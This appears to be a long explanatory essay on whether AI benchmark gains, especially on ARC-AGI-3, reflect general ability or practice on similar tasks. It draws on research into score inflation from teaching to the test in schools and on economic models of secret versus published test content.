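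In July, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup held GPT-5.6 Sol back, because agents do best when they remember what they have done. The company reported that the model scored 38.3 percent instead of 7.8 percent when its hidden reasoning was preserved. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such general settings, provided they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He still ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test.

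So the early scores partly measured forgetting, and some of the apparent increase between July and September comes from a fairer way of testing. The change in testing can't explain most of the progress, since scores with the standard harness alone rose from 0.5 to 81.2 percent in eight months.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra with its provider's harness used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The organizers found that once a frontier model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. They had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

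Whether this means Astra learns new games faster than people do depends on what it had practiced. The people who set the standard were seeing this kind of game for the first time. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of small grid games with unexplained rules, its low action counts would partly reflect that practice. People bring experience too, including years of ordinary video games.

### Better reasoning or practice on similar games?

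When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress toward artificial general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

The records of play give this view some support. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 games by the two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. The models often noticed what a key did without working out why it mattered. They kept mistaking the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, then wasted actions following rules that didn't apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level with a wrong theory about what clicking did, and that theory ruined its play on the second.

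Later models played very differently. Astra wrote itself notes in a made-up algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Opus 5 had already turned some games into algebra and written equations for reflections. These records show that the models found the rules of a particular game and used them, which a program that only recalled answers could not do. The records don't show how the models learned to play this way. Reinforcement learning on similar games could teach a model to take useful notes and test its guesses.

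The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives reasons to think Opus 5's gain may have come from practice. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so it could have trained it on similar puzzles, and it hasn't explained the gain. The timing is only weak evidence, because ARC Prize published preview games in July 2025. Developers of earlier models could also have practiced on the format, yet those models scored almost nothing.

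The better evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Anthropic's own Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its lead over the older Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent and Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of this genre.

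Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that a single bad result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. He added that a game with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

The scoring rule also makes the two gains hard to compare. On ARC-AGI-3, a model that takes three times as many actions as a human scores 11 percent, and one that takes the same number scores 100 percent. A modest improvement in skill can therefore raise the score enormously, and Witness would show a smaller jump if it scores games differently. Even so, Witness is the closest thing to an outside check on Opus 5, and the most natural reading of its results is that the model got better at unfamiliar games, but by less than its ARC-AGI-3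 score suggests.

No comparable check exists for GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and scored much higher. With its provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", barely below its best score. Scoring so high with so little reasoning might be a sign of practiced skill, or it might mean that keeping a full record of the game matters more than reasoning hard about each move.

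Other achievements make it implausible that the models have gained only skill at grid games. Faisal writes that the ARC Prize team pointed to OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The team believes that such work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, including planning, memory and exploration. No developer could have rehearsed those proofs, so they are good evidence that AI's general abilities grew in 2026, but they can't show how much of a 99.9 percent score came from that growth.

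### Comparing scores on public and hidden games

GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap between public and hidden scores on ARC-AGI-3. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested the model in a setup where it could write and run code. In the most demanding version, the model had to write a program that simulated the game and check the program against everything it had seen so far. It completed every level of all 25 public games, with an efficiency score of about 99 percent. The model's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8.

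The 91-point difference isn't a measure of overfitting, because Rodionov's model had code, files and a lasting memory that the official harness didn't provide, and the public games are easier by design. Those games were also online before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so the model may have trained on them. Rodionov says the results show only that the public set is saturated.

OpenAI's 38.3 percent doesn't settle the question either, because it may come from the public games and be hard to compare with official scores. The company illustrated its argument with a public game and described a tripling in its title, though 38.3 is about five times 7.8.

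When the hidden games are both harder than the public ones and different in kind, it is hard to tell whether a gap between public and hidden scores comes from memorization, difficulty or failed transfer. ARC Prize (2026), the organizers' report on the leading entries in June, includes one entrant's warning that results on the public games were a poor guide to the hidden-set ranking. That is frustrating for contestants, but it suggests that the design was working, because tuning a program to the public games didn't reliably improve its hidden-set ranking.

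The semi-private games could have leaked, because commercial models have played them for months, so the fully private games give better evidence about whether a high score requires leaks. Tufa Labs won the Kaggle contest, which uses the fully private games, with 72.56 percent, so a high score is possible without leaked games. Tufa built its entry for this contest, so ARC Prize would count any specialized parts as domain-specific preparation. But the team's June version was fairly general: a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote and ran its own code. Tufa found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse, and credited its progress mostly to better base models and the ability to see the game as a picture.

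The results table also shows that models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores could perform very differently on the new games. Inkling 2 Small, from the startup Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent and 72.4 percent. Some of the difference on ARC-AGI-3 may come from the harness, and the games require exploration and memory that the still puzzles don't. Still, anyone who had taken the ARC-AGI-2 scores as measures of general ability would have expected the two models to do about equally well on the games.

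ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. It describes ARC-AGI-3 as a bounded test whose games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside the test. The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

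## What do secure school tests show about teaching to the test?

School systems have for decades used tests with secret questions in a familiar format. Many American states and districts judge schools by their pupils' scores, and some tie graduation or teachers' pay to them. Teachers therefore have strong reasons to prepare pupils for the test, much as AI developers have reasons to prepare models for a benchmark. Researchers can give the same pupils a different test of the subject to check whether the preparation taught it.

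In *Measuring Up* (2008), the Harvard testing expert Daniel Koretz uses a vocabulary test to explain the problem with teaching to the test. A typical adolescent knows a huge number of words, but a test may ask about only 40. Forty well-chosen words are enough to compare students' vocabularies reasonably well. But a teacher who taught students just those 40 would raise their scores and barely enlarge their vocabularies. Keeping the words secret prevents this, though teachers can still drill a particular sort of word if the tester picks that sort every year.

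### What teachers do to raise scores

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, classified the ways of preparing for a test by what they do to the meaning of a gain. The main categories differ in whether they inflate scores and whether secrecy stops them:

| Response | Example | Does it inflate scores? | Does hiding the items stop it? |
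|---|---|---|---|
| More or better teaching | Extra math lessons | No | No |
| Reallocation | Dropping topics that the test omits | Often | No |
| Coaching | Teaching tricks that suit the test's usual questions | Yes | No |
| Cheating | Showing pupils the questions beforehand, or correcting their answers afterwards | Yes | Only the first kind |

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, give a mathematical account of reallocation. They treat a test score ζ as a function of a pupil's performance π on many separate elements. The test weight of element i is

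λ_i = ∂ζ / ∂π_i

which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. Each element also has an inference weight, meaning its importance to whatever people conclude from the score. Teachers who follow the test weights can raise the score by more than the ability.

Suppose people think a math test weights algebra and geometry equally, but algebra makes up 90 percent of it. Teachers move time from geometry to algebra, and pupils gain 10 points in algebra and lose 10 in geometry. The score rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8 points, while an equally weighted score would not change. The algebra gain is real, but people would wrongly conclude from the total that pupils had improved in math overall.

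Coaching also distorts scores on individual parts of the test. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a preparation book for the Massachusetts state test told pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorizes these ratios can get the question right without learning the theorem. In the terms used earlier for AI models, coaching teaches a shortcut, while reallocation builds a narrow skill. Koretz and Béguin say the line between coaching and reallocation is sometimes vague.

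Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues against the common defense that teaching to the test does no harm if the test matches the official curriculum. A test can cover every item in a curriculum and still present each one in only a few of the many possible ways. Blazar and Pollard (2017), in *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction*, note that aligning lessons with a test could make teaching either better or worse.

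### A district that changed its test

The study closest to an experiment on secrecy is *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991). It took place in a large, poor urban district that used ordinary commercial multiple-choice tests. The district used Test C until 1986, then switched to Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave samples of third graders a second test soon after the district's own.

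The results are in grade equivalents, where 4.3 means the level of an average pupil three months into fourth grade. These are the math scores:

| Second test | Pupils | District's Test B | Second test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test B with different questions | 136 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 1 month |
| Test C, the district's old test | About 750 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 7 months |
| Same content as Test B, different format | 707 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 7 months |

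The first row corresponds to the memorization gap and the other two to the transfer gap. Pupils scored almost the same on new questions of the familiar kind, but most of a school year lower on a different test. The test in the third row included open-ended questions, which are harder for anyone, so the researchers first used scores from pupils in two other districts to put it on the same scale as Test B.

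The district bought ready-made tests, and Koretz and colleagues thought teachers might have taught the specific questions. The first row suggests that this had little effect, but it doesn't rule out a larger one, because pupils had taken Test B a few weeks earlier and that practice could have offset any drop in scores from unfamiliar questions.

The scores are consistent with teaching to the test. When the district switched tests in 1987, the typical school's math score fell from 4.25 to 3.7, partly because the new test's national comparison sample was more recent and stronger. By 1990 the score had recovered to 4.3, but on the old test the typical school scored only 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level. Schools had apparently replaced skill at the old test with skill at the new one. The share of minority pupils had barely changed on average, so a different mix of pupils is an unlikely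 explanation.

Reading results were less consistent. Pupils who took both commercial tests had the same median grade equivalent on each, so preparation evidently doesn't inflate every score. But a different group scored three months lower when the format changed.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that Koretz and colleagues have not identified the district or its tests. The complaint is fair, because nobody can repeat the study. They had promised anonymity to persuade districts to take part, and another district still withdrew weeks before testing, citing the political risk. The published results also cover only one grade in one district.

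### New questions every year

Some critics blame inflated scores on lax security. If they are right, better secrecy would solve most of the problem. Texas is a useful place to check this because the state gave new questions each year and published the old ones, though the format and content hardly changed.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared scores on the Texas state test with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal exam. NAEP served as an audit test, meaning a test of similar content that teachers have little reason to prepare for because it has no consequences for schools. Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as in the rest of the country.

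Some of the learning in fourth-grade math was real. Texas pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well above the national improvement, though their gains on the state test were even larger.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools' average scores on these tests correlated strongly with one another (0.71 to 0.88), but their averages on the state math test were almost uncorrelated with their averages on an open-ended math test (0.02). Twenty schools from one part of Texas are too few to support a firm conclusion, and scores on the two math tests were moderately correlated among individual pupils (0.46).

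Texas's test security wasn't perfect. Teachers gave the test to their own classes, there were documented cases of cheating, and each year's test contained trial questions that might count in a later year. But memorizing last year's published questions would not have helped. Klein and colleagues think intensive practice on the test's usual question types is a plausible cause of the discrepancy. The two exams also differ in content, so some of the discrepancy may not be score inflation.

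*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that New York's eighth-grade math scores rose nearly seven times as much on the state test in three years as they did on NAEP in a four-year period that included those three. State officials publicly called the state test results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

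*"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) analyzed individual questions from math and reading tests in three states to see what teachers could predict. A few curriculum standards, such as "solve linear equations", accounted for many of the points year after year, while the tests consistently left others out. Pupils did better on questions about the standards that had carried more weight in earlier years.

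The study compared standards and didn't track repeated questions. State programs of this kind usually replace most scored questions each year and repeat a few to keep the scale constant, so familiarity with the topic is a likelier explanation than memory of the questions. But testers may favor the same standards that teachers would emphasize anyway, so changes over time are better evidence of teaching to the test. Koretz and colleagues cite research finding that Black and Hispanic pupils narrowed the gap with white pupils on New York's math tests mainly by improving on the predictable standards. Economists have modeled whether teachers would cover more topics if they didn't know which ones would be tested.

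### Why SAT coaching adds so little

The SAT is the main counterexample. Its live questions are secret, but its format is well known and companies sell preparation for it. Even so, careful studies estimate that preparation raises scores only slightly.

Comparing the scores of coached and uncoached students isn't enough to measure the effect of coaching, because students who pay for a course may differ in motivation, family income and earlier scores. In *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, Powers and Rock (1998) surveyed more than 4,000 test takers, about 500 of whom had attended coaching programs, and adjusted for such differences in several ways. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* reports their estimate of the gain from coaching as 13 to 18 points in math. In *SAT Coaching, Bias and Causal Inference*, Briggs used a separate national survey and found gains of about 10 to 28 points in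 math and 3 to 20 in the verbal section.

Some courses may produce much larger gains. The advocacy group FairTest's *Study* describes a class taught by Jack Kaplan whose students gained an average of 73 points in math, compared with 13 for a control group. Kaplan acknowledged the sample was small. Briggs's reply, *Comment* (2002), lists the largest effects from six earlier studies. The two highest, 81 points in verbal and 59 in math, came from studies without control groups.

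Koretz and colleagues give two reasons not to set these results against the school studies. They argue that SAT coaching differs from preparation in schools, and that the research on it is weaker because it relies on statistical adjustment. The first reason is convincing. A commercial course may last 20 or 40 hours, while a school can reshape its teaching for years. Students who skip the course can also practice on their own, so the estimates miss any benefit that both groups get from knowing the test. The second is less convincing, because experiments also find modest effects. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of ten experimental studies in which preparation raised scores by an average of 23.5 points in verbal and 32.7 in math.

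Hao and colleagues also combined 28 experiments and quasi-experiments on various large educational tests. Preparation raised scores by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. They think the gains could come from learning the subject or from skills specific to the test. Even a small coaching effect therefore isn't necessarily score inflation.

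An older synthesis they describe comes closer to measuring how much of the gain from practice secrecy removes. It covered 40 studies in which people took practice tests before the real one. Those who practiced on an identical test gained 0.42 standard deviations, and those who practiced on a different version gained 0.23. Hiding the questions would therefore remove a little under half of the gain. The studies compared only the effects of practice tests, not of months of teaching aimed at the exam.

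Some kinds of test seem harder to coach than others. In research reviewed by Hao and colleagues, coaching raised SAT scores by about 0.15 standard deviations and scores on other aptitude and intelligence tests by 0.43. Quantitative and analytical tasks are more coachable than verbal ones. One likely reason is that verbal questions draw on years of reading, while a few methods can solve many math questions of a familiar type. But verbal tests can still be vulnerable to coaching. In the 1991 study, pupils scored at the 48th percentile in vocabulary on the district's current test but only at the 35th on its old one.

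NAEP's wide coverage should also make it hard for teachers to narrow their lessons to fit the test. It uses far more questions than any pupil could answer in one sitting, gives each pupil a sample of them, and mixes multiple-choice questions with short answers and essays. However, nobody knows how accurately NAEP would measure ability if schools' ratings depended on it, because teachers have had little reason to teach to it. The chapter on accountability in the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) concludes that validity evidence gathered when little is at stake can't justify using a test when the stakes are high. The same problem arises when an AI benchmark's makers validate it on models whose developers have not yet trained for it.

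### Hiding an audit inside the test

A separate audit test has practical drawbacks. NAEP covers only three grades and doesn't run every year, and pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring assessments, which mix audit items into the high-stakes test. The audit items measure the same ability as the ordinary items but avoid the patterns that make the ordinary items predictable.

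Content audit items cover important material that the test usually omits, while style audit items cover the usual material in an unusual way. For example, if every ordinary question on the Pythagorean theorem has a whole-number answer, a style audit item might allow a calculator and have an answer like 7.28. Pupils who had learned only the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 would get it wrong.

Suppose that in the first year pupils get 70 percent of the ordinary items right and 55 percent of the audit items. The difference may mean only that the audit items are harder. Two years later the figures are 85 and 58 percent. Scores rose by 15 points on the ordinary items and by 3 on the audit items, which suggests that about 12 points of the rise are inflation. Researchers used the same method, taking a difference between differences, to measure inflation in the experiment with look-alike AI training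 data.

A tester who includes audit items from the first year has a baseline from before teachers adapted, but doesn't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. Teachers may also come to recognize the audit items. A tester who waits can study the preparation books and target the tricks pupils actually learn, but has no clean baseline. The questions repeated from year to year don't supply one, because preparation can make those easier too. Koretz and Béguin suggest trying the old and new items together where schools have not prepared for the test, though pupils there may not make much effort.

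Koretz and colleagues ran three trials in New York, using the state's math tests in three grades. In two trials, the researchers supplied the audit items, though in one of these they could add at most four to each version of the test. In the third, the state had begun testing previously untested parts of its curriculum, so the new questions served as the audit.

The audit items differed in difficulty from the others, and there was no clean baseline, so the raw gap in scores meant little. The researchers instead checked whether the gap was wider for pupils whom schools had the most incentive to coach, especially those who had scored just below the passing mark the year before. They also checked whether it was wider in schools with more poverty, where earlier studies had found more test preparation. Many comparisons showed the expected pattern, but a number showed no difference. With so few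 audit items, the trials could easily have missed real score inflation. They show that the method can work, but not how many items, or what kind, a tester would need to rely on it.

### How AI models differ from pupils

Truong and colleagues conclude that AI benchmarks need even stricter secrecy than the SAT because a company, unlike a pupil, can record every question. The school studies suggest that stricter secrecy would still leave most of the problem unsolved, since pupils gained from knowing the kind of test even though they had probably never seen the questions in advance.

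People and models differ even more in how much they can practice. Hao and colleagues cite a review in which people's gains from retaking cognitive tests leveled off after about three attempts. A developer can give a model a million practice problems, which produced large gains in an experiment described earlier. The small effects of SAT coaching are therefore a poor guide to how much a developer could raise a model's score.

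Developers may also face less of a trade-off than schools. Klein and colleagues point out that the school day has a fixed length, so hours spent on the test often reduce the time for other subjects. A developer with enough computing power can add practice for a benchmark without cutting other training. The model's other abilities need not suffer, but its benchmark score can still rise much faster than they do.

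## Does uncertainty about what will be tested make developers build broader ability?

Schools could narrow their teaching because they knew roughly what would be on the test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) recounts a remedy that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham suggested in 1830 for exams that select civil servants. He argued that candidates who can't tell which part of a subject will come up have to study all of it. Economists have since found that this works only under certain conditions, some of which may not hold for AI developers.

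### When announcing the questions works better

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) compares a test to police watching for speeding drivers. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine speeders $200. If they hide, speeding for a mile carries a 10 percent chance of a fine, so its expected cost is $20. A driver in no hurry, who gains only $5 a mile from speeding, will drive slowly the whole way. A driver late for a flight, who gains $50 a mile, will speed the whole way. If the police announce where they are, both drivers will slow down for those 10 miles and speed on the other 90, so announcing reduces speeding by the late driver but increases it by the relaxed one.

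A test can likewise include only some of what students should know, and learning each topic takes effort. Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard should be told exactly what the test will cover, because a small chance that a topic will come up won't make them study it. More able students learn more when they are told less about what will be covered. The theory assumes that the number of topics a test can include has a fixed limit, and that students know nothing about themselves that the test's designers don't.

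A leading AI company resembles the able student, since it can cheaply produce practice material for many kinds of task. Lazear's result therefore favors hidden tests for such companies, as long as they can't guess what will be tested. A small team might respond better to being told what will be tested. If translating well into a rare language were one of 100 abilities that a hidden test might check, the team could easily decide that it wasn't worth the work.

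### Hiding how much each part counts

Ederer and colleagues study a different kind of secrecy, in which everyone knows what the tester will measure but not how much each measure will count. In one of their examples, the magazine *U.S. News* ranked law schools by a public formula, and some schools cut their full-time enrollment to raise their median entrance-exam score.

In their theory, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, but only the worker knows which one he finds easier. If the employer publishes a simple formula that pays a set amount for performance on each task, the worker concentrates on the easier one. Even if the worker can choose from a menu of such formulas, no menu gets both types of worker to do some of each task.

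The employer can instead let a coin toss decide which task will earn more. A worker who neglects one task might then lose most of his pay, so a worker who dislikes risk will do some of both. In the simplest version, only the task that the coin picks earns anything, and the worker's efforts differ by

effort on easier task − effort on harder task = ln(λ) / (rβ)

Here λ is how burdensome the worker finds effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, r is his aversion to risk, and β is the pay per unit of performance. The equation holds as long as he works on both tasks. If λ is 1.5 and β is 1, a worker with r = 8 puts 0.19 units of effort into the easier task and 0.14 into the harder one. With r = 4, he puts in 0.22 and 0.12. With r = 1, he ignores the harder task, as he would under a public formula that paid equally for both.

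The coin toss also makes the worker's pay less certain, and the employer has to compensate him for that. Ederer and colleagues prove that a public formula is better if any of these is true:

- The employer knows which task the worker finds easier.
- The worker finds both tasks equally easy, and the errors in measuring them aren't perfectly correlated.
- The worker isn't averse enough to risk for the coin toss to make him do both tasks.
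- The employer's need for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference for one task.

They also prove that the coin toss is better in three extreme cases, as long as the employer values balance enough. In the first, the worker only slightly prefers one task. In the second, he is extremely risk-averse and the employer measures performance very precisely. In the third, the errors in measuring the two tasks are negligible or almost perfectly correlated, so rewarding both tasks does little to spread the risk from those errors. Their numerical results suggest that the coin toss can also be better in less extreme cases.

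AI companies may not be risk-averse in the way this theory requires. If most of the publicity goes to the top-ranked model, a company might prefer to focus on a few tasks and hope they count heavily toward the score.

The theory also compares only simple formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated public formula could do better than the coin toss, though they think workers would struggle to understand it. For an AI leaderboard, the formula needn't be complicated. A tester who can measure every important area could announce that models will be ranked by their weakest area, which rewards balance without secrecy.

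### A tester who doesn't know every important task

Often the tester can't measure everything that matters. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), ask whether secrecy can help even then. An AI developer has its own private benchmarks and may know of important tasks that the tester has never considered. The researchers describe a game with three steps:

1. The tester publishes a scoring rule and a method of choosing tasks, which may be random.
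2. The developer chooses what model to build.
3. The tester chooses the tasks by that method and posts the model's score.

A "task" in this game can be a single question or a whole kind of problem, such as geometry proofs. F is the set of all tasks, and μ(f) is the importance of task f to society, with all the importances adding up to 1. If f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, the model's value to society is

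u(θ) = sum over all tasks of μ(f) × f(θ)

If the tester publishes a fixed set of tasks, a developer who cares only about the posted score has no reason to work on anything outside that set. Truong and colleagues prove that any such set can lead to a bad model, by supposing that a task outside the set matters enormously and requires a different model from the one that scores best. The proof doesn't show that every published test leads to a bad model. Society would lose nothing if training for the published tasks also happened to produce the best performance on everything else.

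Now suppose the tester secretly picks one task at random from those it knows. The developer has a belief π̃(f) about how likely each task is to be the one picked. By the paper's Proposition 2.6, a developer who wants the highest expected score chooses the model that maximizes

sum over all tasks of π̃(f) × f(θ)

This formula includes only the developer's beliefs about the test, not the tester's actual collection of items. If the developer thinks the test has a 30 percent chance of covering proofs, it will train for proofs even if the tester has no proof items. A tester could therefore get a developer to work on tasks the tester has never thought of.

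It also means that choosing tasks at random has no effect by itself. A developer that knows which tasks the tester has expects to score its average across them, so it will train as if the tester had published the list and tested all of them. In Ederer and colleagues' theory, a worker hedges because he dislikes risk, but the developer here doesn't mind risk, so it trains broadly only if it is unsure what kinds of task the tester has.

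Hiding a test's items therefore doesn't change what a developer trains for if the developer can predict the kind of task. If the developer expects the 400 word problems in the hidden test to be about shopping and wages, π̃ puts all its weight on problems of that kind. Secrecy still prevents memorization, but it gives the developer no reason to work on proofs.

Truong and colleagues also put a limit on how much society can lose:

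shortfall ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π̃)

The shortfall is the difference in value between the best possible model and the one the developer chooses. B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π̃. It is 0 when the developer's beliefs match the tasks' importance exactly and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

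Suppose word problems, geometry, proofs and estimation each account for a quarter of what matters. If the developer expects word problems with 40 percent probability and each of the others with 20 percent, TV is 0.15 and the shortfall is at most 0.6B. If the developer is certain that the test will be word problems, TV is 0.75 and the bound is 3B. But the shortfall cannot exceed B, because no model can beat another by more than B on any task. The bound is therefore informative only when TV is below 0.25, which requires the developer's expectations to be fairly close to what matters.

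Truong and colleagues are optimistic about this because developers tend to be well informed about new capabilities, and they cite OpenAI's investment in its own science and math benchmarks. But a developer also has to believe that the tester might test for those capabilities. In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommended a detailed public design, which would weaken that belief because developers could see what the tester doesn't cover. They also acknowledge in that paper that results about secrecy depend on the assumptions behind them, and that openness can be better when test takers respond by improving instead of gaming the test.

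### How long the uncertainty lasts

A score based on one task is too noisy for a leaderboard, so testers use many tasks and run the test repeatedly. Each time, the developer learns more about what the tester tends to ask. For this repeated game, Truong and colleagues prove that

shortfall ≤ 4B × m / (m + |F|)

where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen so far and |F| is the total number of tasks that exist. The proof makes generous assumptions. All tasks matter equally, and the developer knows about every one. It starts with correct beliefs and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen |F| tasks.

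With 200 tasks in total and 10 revealed per round, the bound rises as follows:

| Round | Tasks seen (m) | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.19B |
| 3 | 30 | 0.52B |
| 6 | 60 | 0.92B |
| 7 | 70 | 1.04B |
| 20 | 200 | 2.00B |

The bound is uninformative from round 7 onward, since the shortfall can't exceed B anyway. For any number of tasks, it becomes uninformative once m exceeds a third of |F|.

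Truong and colleagues write that the shortfall itself eventually approaches 4B, which is impossible. A rising upper bound also doesn't prove that the shortfall rises. If the tester's tasks were a fair sample of everything important, a developer who learned exactly what the tester asks would train for the right things. Learning what the tester asks does harm when the selection of tasks is biased. If it contains no proofs, for example, the developer gradually discovers that it can neglect them.

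The theory suggests testers should reveal few tasks per round, even though this makes scores noisier. They may be unable to do this with the leading commercial models, because the company could log the entire test each time they run it.

### Correcting what the test leaves out

Truong and colleagues propose that testers keep adjusting the test to give more weight to underweighted tasks. In each round, the tester discovers one such task, and a task is more likely to be discovered the further its share of the test falls below its importance. The tester then moves a fraction ρ of the test's weight to that task and similar ones. Testers could find these gaps through user complaints, which are more likely when failures are serious, or by auditing the test's coverage.

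In their bound for this version of the game, the part that comes from the test's original bias shrinks by the fraction ρ every round. If ρ is 0.1, about 35 percent of it remains after 10 rounds and 12 percent after 20. The bound also includes an error from the corrections themselves, because each one shifts weight to a particular group of tasks instead of spreading it correctly. In one simulation, this error term was about 0.4 on scores that can't exceed 1, so the proof guarantees much less than a full recovery.

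The simulations used results from 48 AI models on the 13,542 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Truong and colleagues estimated eight underlying skills from these results and created a pool of 400 tasks that drew on them. The simulated tester knew 90 tasks, which together used only four of the eight skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the skills, so getting better at one meant getting worse at another.

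When the tester ran the test once, publishing a fixed set of tasks led the developer to neglect the four skills the set didn't cover, no matter how many tasks the tester published. A random, secret choice did better, and its advantage grew with the number of skills the developer knew about. A developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result.

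In the repeated version, which ran for 200 rounds, the shortfall kept growing if the tester never corrected the test, and it grew faster when the tester revealed more tasks. When the tester shifted 10 or 20 percent of the weight each round, the shortfall peaked and then declined. The total shortfall was largest when the tester revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default. Even then, it was around 8, or about 0.04 per round. In the best settings, the total was under 0.1.

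The researchers also derived a formula for how many tasks to reveal per round, which balances noisy scores against leaked information. When ρ was 0.01, it recommended about 10 tasks, but 3 worked best in the simulation. When ρ was 0.1, it recommended about 12, but 34 worked best. The researchers note that with the faster correction, a wide range of choices did almost equally well.

This experiment shows how the theory behaves with a realistic set of questions. It didn't involve training an AI model, and it can't show that real developers would respond to uncertainty by training more broadly. The fixed budget is also a strong assumption. If a company can buy more computing power, a narrow test would do less harm to its model's other abilities than the simulation suggests.

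Real testers may also correct their tests too slowly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

### Testing more kinds of task

A tester who knows about many kinds of task can include them all, which makes specializing less rewarding. Suppose practice on one kind of task inflates a model's score on it by 18 points. The total score also rises by 18 points if the test contains only that kind, but by only 0.45 points if the test averages 40 kinds. The developer would then have to prepare for all 40 to gain the full 18.

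A large developer can train for every kind of task that it knows is on the test. With 100,000 practice problems for each of 40 kinds, it would need 4 million, and the generate-and-check loop described earlier can produce that many. Wide coverage makes this preparation more expensive but can't prevent it.

Whether that would be a problem depends on what the 40 kinds have in common. If they included most of what people mean by mathematical reasoning, a developer who trained for all of them would have built most of that ability, and the higher score would be accurate. This is the strongest argument for wide coverage, because it doesn't depend on the developer being uncertain. But all 40 might be short problems with a single answer that a program can check. A model could then learn to solve every kind and still be unable to write a proof or notice that a question makes no sense.

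Averages can also hide a weak area. A model that scores 90 percent in 19 areas and 30 percent in one averages 87, the same as a model that scores 87 in all 20. A hospital or a bank might care a great deal about which area scored 30. Averages can hide a strong area too. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low score on its overall index despite being very capable in its own field.

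Publishing a score for each kind of task would help, but it requires a lot of items. If a tester spreads 400 items evenly over 40 kinds of task, each kind gets 10. For a model that would solve 80 percent of every kind, the overall score has a standard error of 2 points, but the score for each kind has a standard error of almost 13 points. The model would probably get half or fewer of the items right on at least one kind through bad luck. Ranking models by their weakest kind of task would therefore mostly measure luck unless the test were much larger.

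### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Benchmarks mostly rank models in similar orders, which might not happen if developers built only narrow skills. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as math, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

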